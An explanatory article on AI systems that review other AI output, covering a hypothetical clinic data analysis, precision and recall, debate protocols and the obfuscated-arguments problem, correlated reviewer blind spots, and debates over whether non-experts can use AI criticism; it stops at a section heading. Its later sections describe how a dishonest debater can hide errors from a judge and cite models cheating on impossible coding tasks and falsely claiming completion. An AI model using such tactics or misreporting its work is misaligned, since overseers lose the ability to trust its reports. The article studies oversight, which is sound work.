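# AI agents that review other AI output, and the risks of relying on their feedback without understanding it

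## What AI reviewers do, and what is left to the human

AI review is the use of AI systems to look for faults in another AI system's work. The author model produces the work, which may be a program, a data analysis or a scientific paper. An AI reviewer examines the work and writes critiques, each stating something wrong with it, such as "the total in row 12 leaves out December". Several AI reviewers that examine the same work form a panel. Each usually has an assigned role, which is an instruction to act as a particular expert or look for a particular kind of fault. The overseer is the human who reads the critiques and decides what to do with the work.

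AI review addresses two problems: AI systems now write more than people can read, and some of what they write is too difficult for the person who has to approve it. For the second problem, it relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, which *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with programming bugs. An overseer who would never have noticed a bug may still recognise it once a critique identifies the line. This is plausible for a programmer, but much less obvious for someone who cannot program.

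The idea of using AI to review AI output comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hypothesizing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to critique summaries, including their own, without a debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained specifically to critique code. Debate has remained a research programme, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for it to keep an AI research agent honest. Meanwhile, review agents became products. OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside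 code changes a day by October 2025, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic released a team of reviewing agents in March 2026, and in November 2026 it added an agent that can approve some changes itself.

### One analysis and its reviewers

In a hypothetical case, the manager of twelve clinics wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. Six clinics sent reminders last year and six did not. She gives an author model a file of 40,000 appointments, half from each group. The model writes a script, runs it and returns a two-page report. Patients missed 20% of appointments at the clinics without reminders and 15% at the clinics with them. The report describes this gap as far larger than chance would explain and recommends sending reminders at all twelve clinics.

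Three AI reviewers now receive the script, the file and the report. All three may run on the same underlying model, with different instructions: one has the role of a statistician, one of a person who knows how clinics work, one of a programmer. Each works in a separate session and returns four critiques. Six of the twelve matter here:

- Programmer: the script deletes 1,200 appointments whose outcome field is blank, all from clinics with reminders.
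- Clinic expert: a blank outcome often means that the patient never came.
- Statistician: the script treats 40,000 appointments as independent, but whole clinics either sent reminders or did not. The comparison is really six clinics against six, and the margin of error is far too narrow.
- Statistician: the script uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, which is invalid here because a yes-or-no outcome does not follow a bell curve.
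- Programmer: thousands of appointment numbers occur more than once, so the script should delete the duplicates.
- Clinic expert: the six clinics with reminders are all in the town centre, where patients may always have missed fewer appointments.

A coordinating agent then turns the twelve critiques into one list. It merges the first two because they describe the same fault. The merged critique is more useful than either alone, because counting the blank rows as missed raises the rate of missed appointments at the reminder clinics from 15% to 20%, and the whole effect disappears. The agent merges one other pair, which leaves ten critiques, and then drops two. One wrongly claims that the script does not handle missing files. The other, the remark about the town centre, can't be checked because the file holds no appointments from before the reminders. The manager receives the remaining eight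 critiques, with the most serious first.

Working systems follow much the same pattern. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialist reviewers under a coordinator that removes duplicate findings and judges severity. The company adopted this design after a single general prompt produced mostly noise. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that search for bugs in parallel and then verify them to filter out false ones. The verification step resembles a single turn of a debate, but neither company describes one agent defending the work and another attacking it before a judge. Arguments about debate therefore need further support before they can be applied to a panel of reviewers.

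An AI reviewer assigned a role often receives extra documents along with its instructions. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for software teams, follows a change to an insurer's website through three review passes, which check for bugs, security problems and compliance with the plan. The compliance pass reports that a panel on the page requests fresh data every time the page redraws, although the plan calls for storing the data because the older system behind the site allows only 50 requests a second. According to Anthropic, the compliance pass found this only because it reads the plan. A reviewer with the same role but no access to the plan would have had nothing to compare the code with. When several reviewers with different roles outperform a single reviewer, the cause may therefore be the roles, the extra documents or the greater number of attempts.

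### Critiques, scores and tests

The manager could instead have asked for a score, which is a number or a verdict on the whole work, such as "6 out of 10" or "contains a flaw: yes". Saunders and colleagues trained their models on three separate tasks: saying whether an answer had any flaw, writing a critique of it, and judging whether a given critique was valid. The manager can only trust or distrust a bare score, because it gives her nothing to examine, while a critique shows her where to look and so gives her a chance to discover that the critique itself is wrong.

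The fact that an AI reviewer wrote a critique is weak evidence of a fault, because a model asked for criticism tends to produce some. Saunders and colleagues made their models write a critique even of a perfect answer, and used a separate yes-or-no score to tell whether a critique was worth asking for.

A computer can run a test, and the result does not depend on how well anyone argues. Counting the rows before and after the script's deletion step gives 40,000 and 38,800, which shows that the script deletes rows. An AI reviewer that can run code can include such results in its critique. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer able to read and run the whole codebase caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change.

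However, tests can settle only some questions. The row count proves the deletion but doesn't show what a blank field means at the front desk. The remark about the town centre was a serious objection, but the coordinating agent dropped it because it couldn't be tested against the file. A panel that favours objections it can check will report some kinds of fault more readily than others.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

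Suppose the clinic analysis contains ten real faults. Of the eight critiques that reach the manager, six describe real faults and two are false alarms. Recall, the share of real faults that the reviewers find, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. One false alarm is the complaint about the bell curve, which does not matter with thousands of appointments in each group, because the average of so many yes-or-no outcomes closely follows a bell curve. The other concerns the repeated appointment numbers. Each clinic starts its numbering at 1, so the "duplicates" are different appointments.

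The coordinating agent affected both measures when it dropped one real fault and one false alarm.

| | Reports | Real faults among them | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coordinating agent drops any | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 70% |
| After it drops two | 8 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 75% |

Stricter filtering usually has this effect, and a more talkative reviewer the opposite one. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques cover more of the real problems and are also more likely to contain invented ones. Developers have to choose a point on that scale. Trębacz and colleagues chose precision, and accepted somewhat lower recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They judge a reported fault by its expected value:

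P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

How useful an AI reviewer is depends partly on who reads its reports. In an invented example, catching a real fault early saves four hours, checking a report takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes one more hour. At 75% precision, each report saves an average of 0.75 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 hours, and the saving falls to zero at 30% precision. If the overseer has to learn some statistics before she can check the reports, and each check takes three hours, the average becomes 3 − 3 − 0.25, a loss of a quarter of an hour per report, even though the reviewer's precision has not changed.

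The formula has no term for faults that nobody reports. Adding one is hard in ordinary work, because measuring recall requires a complete list of the real faults, which the manager doesn't have. She sees eight critiques and cannot know that four faults are missing. Researchers get around this by putting errors into the work themselves or by using errors that someone has already found. The second approach cannot show whether the reviewer is right when it reports something new, a limit that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

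### What the overseer decides

The manager has eight critiques and a report she wants to send to her board. She calls two receptionists, who confirm that they leave the outcome blank when a patient misses an appointment. She immediately rejects the critique about repeated numbers because she knows how the clinics number their appointments. An overseer without that knowledge might have told the author model to delete thousands of genuine records.

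The two critiques about the t-test are harder for her to judge. Both concern the same line of the script, use statistical vocabulary, and call the result unreliable. She can't tell from the wording which one removes the basis for the claim that the gap is larger than chance would explain, and which one has no substance. She is an expert on clinic practice but a non-expert overseer on statistics, meaning she could not judge that work unaided. Most people who use AI for anything substantial are probably in a similar mixed position.

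If she accepts every critique, the author model will repair six real faults and make two needless changes, one of them damaging. Using her own judgement improves on this only if she is more likely to reject a false alarm than a sound critique. If she picks by tone or length, she may do worse than if she had accepted the whole list. Even perfect judgement would leave the four unreported faults in place. OpenAI described a related limit in its CriticGPT announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), writing that on an extremely complex task even an expert with a model's help may fail to evaluate the answer correctly.

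Software companies have changed where the human fits into this procedure within a single year. When Anthropic launched its reviewing agents in March 2026, it said that approving a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, was "still a human call". In its guide for teams, the panel looks for faults, and the engineer judges whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also warns in the guide that the code-hosting site GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so a team that wants a human decision has to name human owners.

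By October the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had relaxed that rule for itself. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* describes an automatic classifier that sorts each change by risk: low-risk changes that pass the automated checks need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) offered customers something similar, an agent that reviews and fixes changes and approves those that a team's written policy allows. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approving agent in observe-only mode, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). It also warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, a warning included in the headline of ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship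 service hands the reins to agents*.

Under such a policy, the overseer decides in advance which kinds of work need human review instead of judging each piece herself. To do this, she has to know where the AI reviewers are reliable. That is a broader question than whether one critique is sound, and a non-expert has less evidence for answering it.

### The two questions, and the evidence on them

AI reviewers may tend to miss the same faults as the model whose output they review, and this risk is clearest when the reviewer and the author are the same model. That arrangement is common. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given two tasks. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to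 review the code those agents wrote.

The overseer may not be able to tell a sound critique from an unsound one. In the same survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding. Still, these respondents work in software engineering, and an overseer from outside the field starts with less expertise.

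Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Theory shows what another reviewer could add under stated assumptions. In experiments with known errors or human overseers, researchers can count successes and failures, but usually on short tasks whose answers they already know. Observations of deployed systems and reports of single cases are closer to ordinary use, but the full list of faults is almost never known, and a single case cannot show how often its outcome occurs.

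## Theory: how much a further AI reviewer can add

The argument for AI review depends on finding faults in work being easier than producing it. An author has to get every step right, but a critic can show that the work is faulty by finding one wrong step. Checking an alleged fault is usually easier still. In the clinic example, row counts confirmed that appointments had been deleted.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers have witnesses, meaning pieces of evidence that prove an error and that a person can check by looking at a short excerpt of the work. Examples include a failing test, a counterexample, or a contradiction between two passages. Fields that depend on subjective evaluation lack witnesses. A single critique can also lack one, as the clinic expert's remark about the town centre does.

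The critic's advantage largely disappears when the task is to approve work. A reviewer needs only one witness to reject a report, but to approve it with certainty would have to establish that it contains no faults, which may be as hard as writing a faultless report. Marro and colleagues accept this limit, and if nobody produces a valid witness, they conclude only that the answer survived these particular critics and this amount of checking.

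### Debate as a formal version of the argument

Irving and colleagues extend the argument to cases where the critique is hard to judge. A second AI system may point out a flaw that a person overlooked, but its objection may be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement has to answer only the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

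"AI safety via debate" models the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, to show how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If it is given a proposed solution to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With two debaters and enough rounds, it can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

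For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. The judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false claim about a billion numbers with some subtraction and one test.

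This works only if Bob picks a wrong half every time, and he may have to count the primes himself to do that. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and give several reasons why human debates might go wrong. One is that many judgements combine different lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one.

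The judge's share of the work can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against its two inputs. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, and the bound doesn't include the work Bob does to find the error.

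### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how people debated physics questions under rules based on this theory. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false. The honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, so he can only object that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof. Barnes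 and Christiano think a judge might see through this trick, because the honest proof is much easier to check. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues for that claim, then repeats the procedure many times. If the answer is wrong, he ends up with several false claims scattered among true ones, and he doesn't know which are false.

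Checking a sample of steps is unlikely to reveal the flaw in an argument like this. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong. An overseer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. In the other 98% of cases she sees 20 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound. A long program or data analysis can have the same structure even if nobody intends to deceive.

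Barnes and Christiano hoped debate could verify any conclusion supported by a human-checkable argument, however long. They now think this was too optimistic. In their view, we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They also believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

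### Replies to the problem

One reply comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which describes rules under which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, so a person could assess a long contract by reading a few sentences of it. But a debater has to write out the complete argument in a form that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. For software, this would mean documenting in detail why every piece of the code works.

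*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the critic's task. Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's supporting claims rather than having to find the false step. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose Alice's argument rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she earns very little. She therefore gains nothing from hiding an error so well that she can't find it herself.

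The same idea applies to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests there.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If a sound proof has 100 necessary steps and Bob gives each an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 37% chance. The protocol is therefore guaranteed to succeed only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Stability has been hard to define correctly, and an earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

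Those three co-authors and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is actually false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she cites. If Bob picks one of her cited papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of exposing her, and ten random picks raise that to about 94%.

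If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper would overturn it. Bob would otherwise have to check all 50, but under the new protocol he wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example and 50 in the example with 99 papers. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. If each supporting claim rests on further claims, through d levels, his chance of reaching an error at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 for each debate, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the error. With 99 claims at every branching point, checking everything across three levels would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement.

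These results help least with the kind of work that AI reviewers most often see. One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof or break a program, so ρ may be as large as the number of steps. The clinic report is fragile in the same way, because its conclusion depends on what a blank outcome means. Bob's strategy still suggests a way for reviewers to help, since he can say that too much depends on a claim without knowing whether it is false. An AI reviewer could likewise report that the whole effect disappears if blank outcomes were missed appointments, and leave the manager to find out whether they were.

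### When reviewers miss the same faults

In debate, training rewards the critic for defeating the author. A panel usually involves no such contest, but that may not matter much. In tests with AI judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that a single critique provided most of the benefit of a debate (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). A panel mainly provides more attempts at finding faults, which add less when the reviewers miss the same things.

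Suppose each of three AI reviewers finds 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they find 93.6% of faults.

Now suppose that 30% of faults are invisible to all three reviewers. Each reviewer still finds 60% of all faults, so it finds 60 out of every 70 visible ones, or six sevenths. The chance that all three miss a visible fault is (1/7)³, or about 0.3%. Together they find 0.7 × (1 − 0.003), or about 69.8%, of all faults. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot raise this above 70%.

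In general, if each reviewer has recall r, a share b of faults is invisible to everyone, and misses are otherwise independent, then n reviewers together find this share of the faults:

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − r / (1 − b))ⁿ]

| Reviewers | Faults found if misses are independent | Faults found if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 99.99% | just under 70% |

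The 30% figure is invented, but the risk is real. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Testing reviewers individually would not reveal the difference, because each finds 60% of faults in both cases. Comparing their reports could mislead an overseer. Suppose there are 100 faults, 30 of which no reviewer can detect. Two reviewers find 60 each, and about 51 of these are the same. The overseer might reason, as ecologists do when estimating animal populations, that the second reviewer found about 51 of the 60 faults the first one found, so it finds about 86% of all faults, and there are about 70 in total. She would then conclude that a panel of three had found practically all the faults, when the 30 undetectable ones remained.

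A less capable reviewer that misses different faults would help more than another reviewer of the same kind. A fourth reviewer of the same kind raises the share of faults found from 69.8% to just under 70%. A reviewer that finds only 15% of faults, all of which the others miss, raises it to 84.8%. Such a reviewer could be a different model, a person who knows the clinics, or a simple automated test.

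### What approval is worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pieces of work, 200 contain one fault each and 800 are sound. A reviewer flags 60% of the faulty pieces and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so it approves 80 faulty pieces and 720 sound ones. The chance that a piece contains a fault falls from 20% before the review to 10% (80 out of 800) after one approval.

Suppose the overseer accepts only works that all three reviewers approve. If their false alarms are independent, 583 sound works pass. If their misses are independent too, only about 13 faulty works pass, and the chance of a fault in an approved work falls to about 2.1%. With the shared blind spot, about 60 faulty works pass and the chance of a fault is about 9.4%. In that case, the second and third approvals barely reduce the chance of a fault below what it was after the first, although the overseer probably finds a unanimous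 panel much more convincing.

The extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. The chance that at least one of n reviewers wrongly flags a sound work is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one reviewer, 27% for three and 65% for ten. With the shared blind spot, three reviewers catch about 20 more faulty works than one does and wrongly flag 137 more sound ones. Ten reviewers wrongly flag 304 more sound works than three do and catch, on average, less than one more faulty work.

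The overseer could instead act only when at least two of the three reviewers flag a work. With the shared blind spot, she then catches 132 faulty works, compared with 140 when she acts on any single flag, but the number of sound works she wrongly acts on falls from 217 to 22. Under this rule, the panel catches more faulty works than one reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, mainly because the reviewers confirm each other's findings.

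This benefit disappears if the reviewers also share their false alarms. If all three wrongly flag the same 80 sound works, requiring two flags removes none of those false alarms. This could easily happen with copies of one model. If the model has learned a mistaken rule about t-tests, for instance, every copy may raise the same objection, and their agreement would make the objection look stronger than it is.

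### How the assumptions change the numbers

The example divides faults sharply into visible and invisible ones, but many real faults are probably just hard to notice. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, which again averages 60%. Three reviewers then find about 83% of all faults, and ten find nearly 99%. More copies of a model help only with faults that it notices at least occasionally, and an overseer can't tell from a few failed attempts whether a fault is one of these.

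The approval figures also assume, artificially, that reviewers never raise a false alarm about a work with an invisible fault. Works with invisible faults therefore always pass, while larger panels reject more of the sound works through false alarms. As a result, a work approved unanimously by ten reviewers has a 17.7% chance of a fault, which is higher than after approval by one. It is more realistic to assume that reviewers raise false alarms about faulty works at the same 10% rate as for sound works. The chance of a fault is then 9.1% after one approval and 7.0% after three, and it stays at about 7% however many more reviewers approve.

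In the example, all faults are also equally serious and every reviewer has the same recall. In practice, a panel that catches 70% of faults could catch nearly all of the serious ones or hardly any. Assigned roles and extra documents could also let one reviewer catch faults that the others never notice, which would raise the 70% limit, but a role that only changes the wording of the critiques would not.

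## Arguments over whether a non-expert can use AI criticism

Even if a panel found every fault in the clinic report, the manager would still have to decide which critiques to act on, and she can't judge the statistical ones unaided. People who hire experts in unfamiliar fields face the same difficulty, and much of the argument about AI criticism starts from their experience. Most of the argument concerns alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some developers hope to leave much of this research to AI systems, and would then have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

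### Hiring an expert in an unfamiliar field

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who wrote the post, thinks something like this happens by default when people pay for thinking they could not do themselves. In his view, a better expert doesn't help much, because the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck. He lists several schemes that leave this bottleneck in place, including having a second model look for flaws in the first model's proposals while a human judges.

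One of his worries is the illusion of transparency, in which the client wrongly believes she has understood the expert. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. The model produces text that would plausibly follow such a question, not a forecast, and nobody notices the difference. Colleagues inspect its internal workings and find no sign of deception, so their boss trusts the answer.

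A critique can mislead in the same way. The AI statistician objects that the script treats 40,000 appointments as independent, which in statistics means that one outcome gives no information about another. The manager could think this means an independent body should have collected the data, and pay an outside firm to collect it again. She would think she had addressed the critique, but the margin of error would still be far too narrow.

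Wentworth also argues that a client can't tell real experts from confident impostors. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says that people without taste can't hire good designers, because they can't judge a portfolio and awards mostly follow fashion. With AI, the client chooses a prompt or training method instead of a person. The manager can instruct a model to act as a statistician, but that doesn't guarantee sound statistics, and she can't distinguish a prompt that produces them from one that produces a fluent imitation.

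If the client doesn't notice a failure, she can't correct it by trial and error either. Suppose the manager dismisses the critique about deleted rows and sends reminders from all twelve clinics. Suppose also that the reminder software leads receptionists to leave the outcome blank, so the six new clinics start doing it too. Next year the same script deletes those rows as well. The rate of missed appointments at the new clinics seems to fall from 20% to 15%, and she takes this as confirmation that she was right.

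Wentworth's argument applies more to critiques whose support the manager can't follow, such as the two about the t-test, than to critiques she can confirm herself, such as the one about deleted rows.

She might try asking another AI system which of those two is right. DirectedEvolution, a commenter on Wentworth's post, made a similar suggestion that people who can't yet verify an AI system might still be able to verify proposed methods of verification. Wentworth replied that this would be like the client from the sketch, who doesn't understand lines and colours, hiring someone to work out how to check the drawing. She would then have to judge the method of checking. He thinks she would do better to try drawing a few lines herself.

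His own remedies are better interfaces and better-informed clients. His example of a better interface comes from an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But an interface designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, which takes the expertise that the client lacks. He puts more hope in clients learning the subject, and expects even partial knowledge to help. On this view, the manager might gain more from spending an afternoon learning what "independent" means than from adding a fourth AI reviewer.

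### Products that no single person understands

Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that Wentworth's argument "proves way too much". He wrote that people regularly and successfully pay for thinking they could not do themselves, because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. The head of Boeing could not design a whole modern aircraft, and Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, yet both products work.

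Wentworth answered that many buyers could have done the work themselves, and that most other successes depend on standardised work and on experts who can judge one another. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. When Paulson brought up Boeing, Wentworth added that a leader needs to be able to do any individual piece of the work that isn't a standard product, but not the whole job. He thinks Steve Jobs more or less met this condition at Apple, but doubts that anyone does at Boeing, and guesses that its planes are "wildly suboptimal" as a result.

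He concedes a good deal in his guess about Boeing, because a non-expert who ends up with a safe but suboptimal aircraft has still gained a lot from other people's expertise. His point about mutual judgement is more convincing. The head of an aircraft maker relies on engineers who check one another's calculations, on regulators who know the subject, and on test flights, whose results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the design.

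DirectedEvolution emphasized this last kind of evidence. Apollo 11 was hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Louis XV, by contrast, had the money and status to reward the inventor of a smallpox vaccine, but his contemporaries had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth largely accepted this account.

Noticing a fault also doesn't guarantee that a non-expert can get it fixed. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers and got a slow, buggy one. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people don't need to be programmers to see that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not afford to keep paying developers until he found a competent one. The uncle also noticed only faults that show up in use, and would probably have missed a security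 hole.

Steven Byrnes objected that people too ignorant to recognise a good solution from an AI system will presumably fail without AI too. The comparison with working without AI also matters for AI review, because the manager would otherwise have sent the original report to her board. Wentworth replied that people who want to hand over alignment research usually haven't tried to understand the problem very deeply. This is a stronger reason to learn the subject before relying on AI than to refuse its help.

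### Is checking really easier?

Paulson's objection assumes that checking work is generally easier than doing it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* attributes this intuition to a biased choice of examples. People tend to think of problems such as guessing a password, which belong to the class NP and so have solutions that are easy to check. A business plan or a safety argument may not be as easy to check.

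In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy defends the assumption. She argues that if it were mostly false, people with correct solutions would be no more convincing than people with wrong ones, and open debate would not work at all. She doesn't think the world is like that. But her argument shows only that understanding an idea is often easier than inventing it. A reader may follow every step of the clinic report and still fail to ask about the blank fields.

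In the discussion of his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that a single property people can't verify is enough to block outsourcing if their survival depends on it. The blank outcomes in the clinic report are a less dramatic example, since they could make the recommendation worthless even if every other part of the report were sound. Wentworth doesn't claim that most things are hard to check, and he writes in the same post that he sees a real chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it to usually work.

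### Can AI reviewers be the other experts?

If non-experts can rely on experts because experts judge one another, a panel of AI reviewers might provide the same check on AI criticism. The overseer would then trust the panel much as a patient trusts the medical profession.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Likewise, a manager who can't evaluate a critique could ask how often the reviewer has been right before.

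AI reviewers suit this approach better than people do in one respect, which is that they can be tested more thoroughly than a hospital could test a surgeon. A developer can run a reviewer on thousands of pieces of work with known errors and count how many it finds, and every copy of that version will behave much as the tested one did. But the results apply only to similar work, and the manager may not know whether her analysis resembles the test cases. A reviewer that reliably finds programming errors could still often overlook misread clinic data.

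Agreement among AI reviewers is much weaker evidence than a measured track record. Doctors who agree with each other have trained in different places, seen different patients, and can lose their licences for serious mistakes, whereas reviewers that run on the same model share all their training and have no career to protect. If they also share blind spots, a unanimous panel adds little to a single opinion.

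Experts can also agree on something false for a long time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. These physicists were experts who could judge one another's work, yet they gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel that never learns whether its past critiques were right has no such source of correction.

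### Tasks that experts also judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider overseers who are themselves experts. In their scenario, a developer uses AI agents to do alignment research on its next model. People or agents then combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be catastrophically wrong because producing it involves tasks that nobody supervises well.

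Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise: people can't fully specify what makes something a bus, but they recognise one in a photograph. The worrying ones are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as those for which "human judgement is systematically flawed". One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about the behaviour of a more capable one. In the clinic case, the closest equivalent is deciding whether the town-centre location could explain the result.

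Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why human reviewers may find AI mistakes harder to catch:

- Developers train AI agents on human approval. Training removes the errors that people notice, so the ones that remain are mostly errors that people miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to look for that.
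- A solution for very advanced AI may depend on arguments or concepts that people can't follow at all.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate human researchers.

The evidence for these arguments is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch. The figures show that models produce misleading work, but give little indication of how much of it goes unnoticed.

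All four reasons apply to AI reviewers as well as to author models. For instance, if a developer trains a reviewer on whether people like its critiques, the false alarms that remain after training will tend to be the convincing ones.

### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

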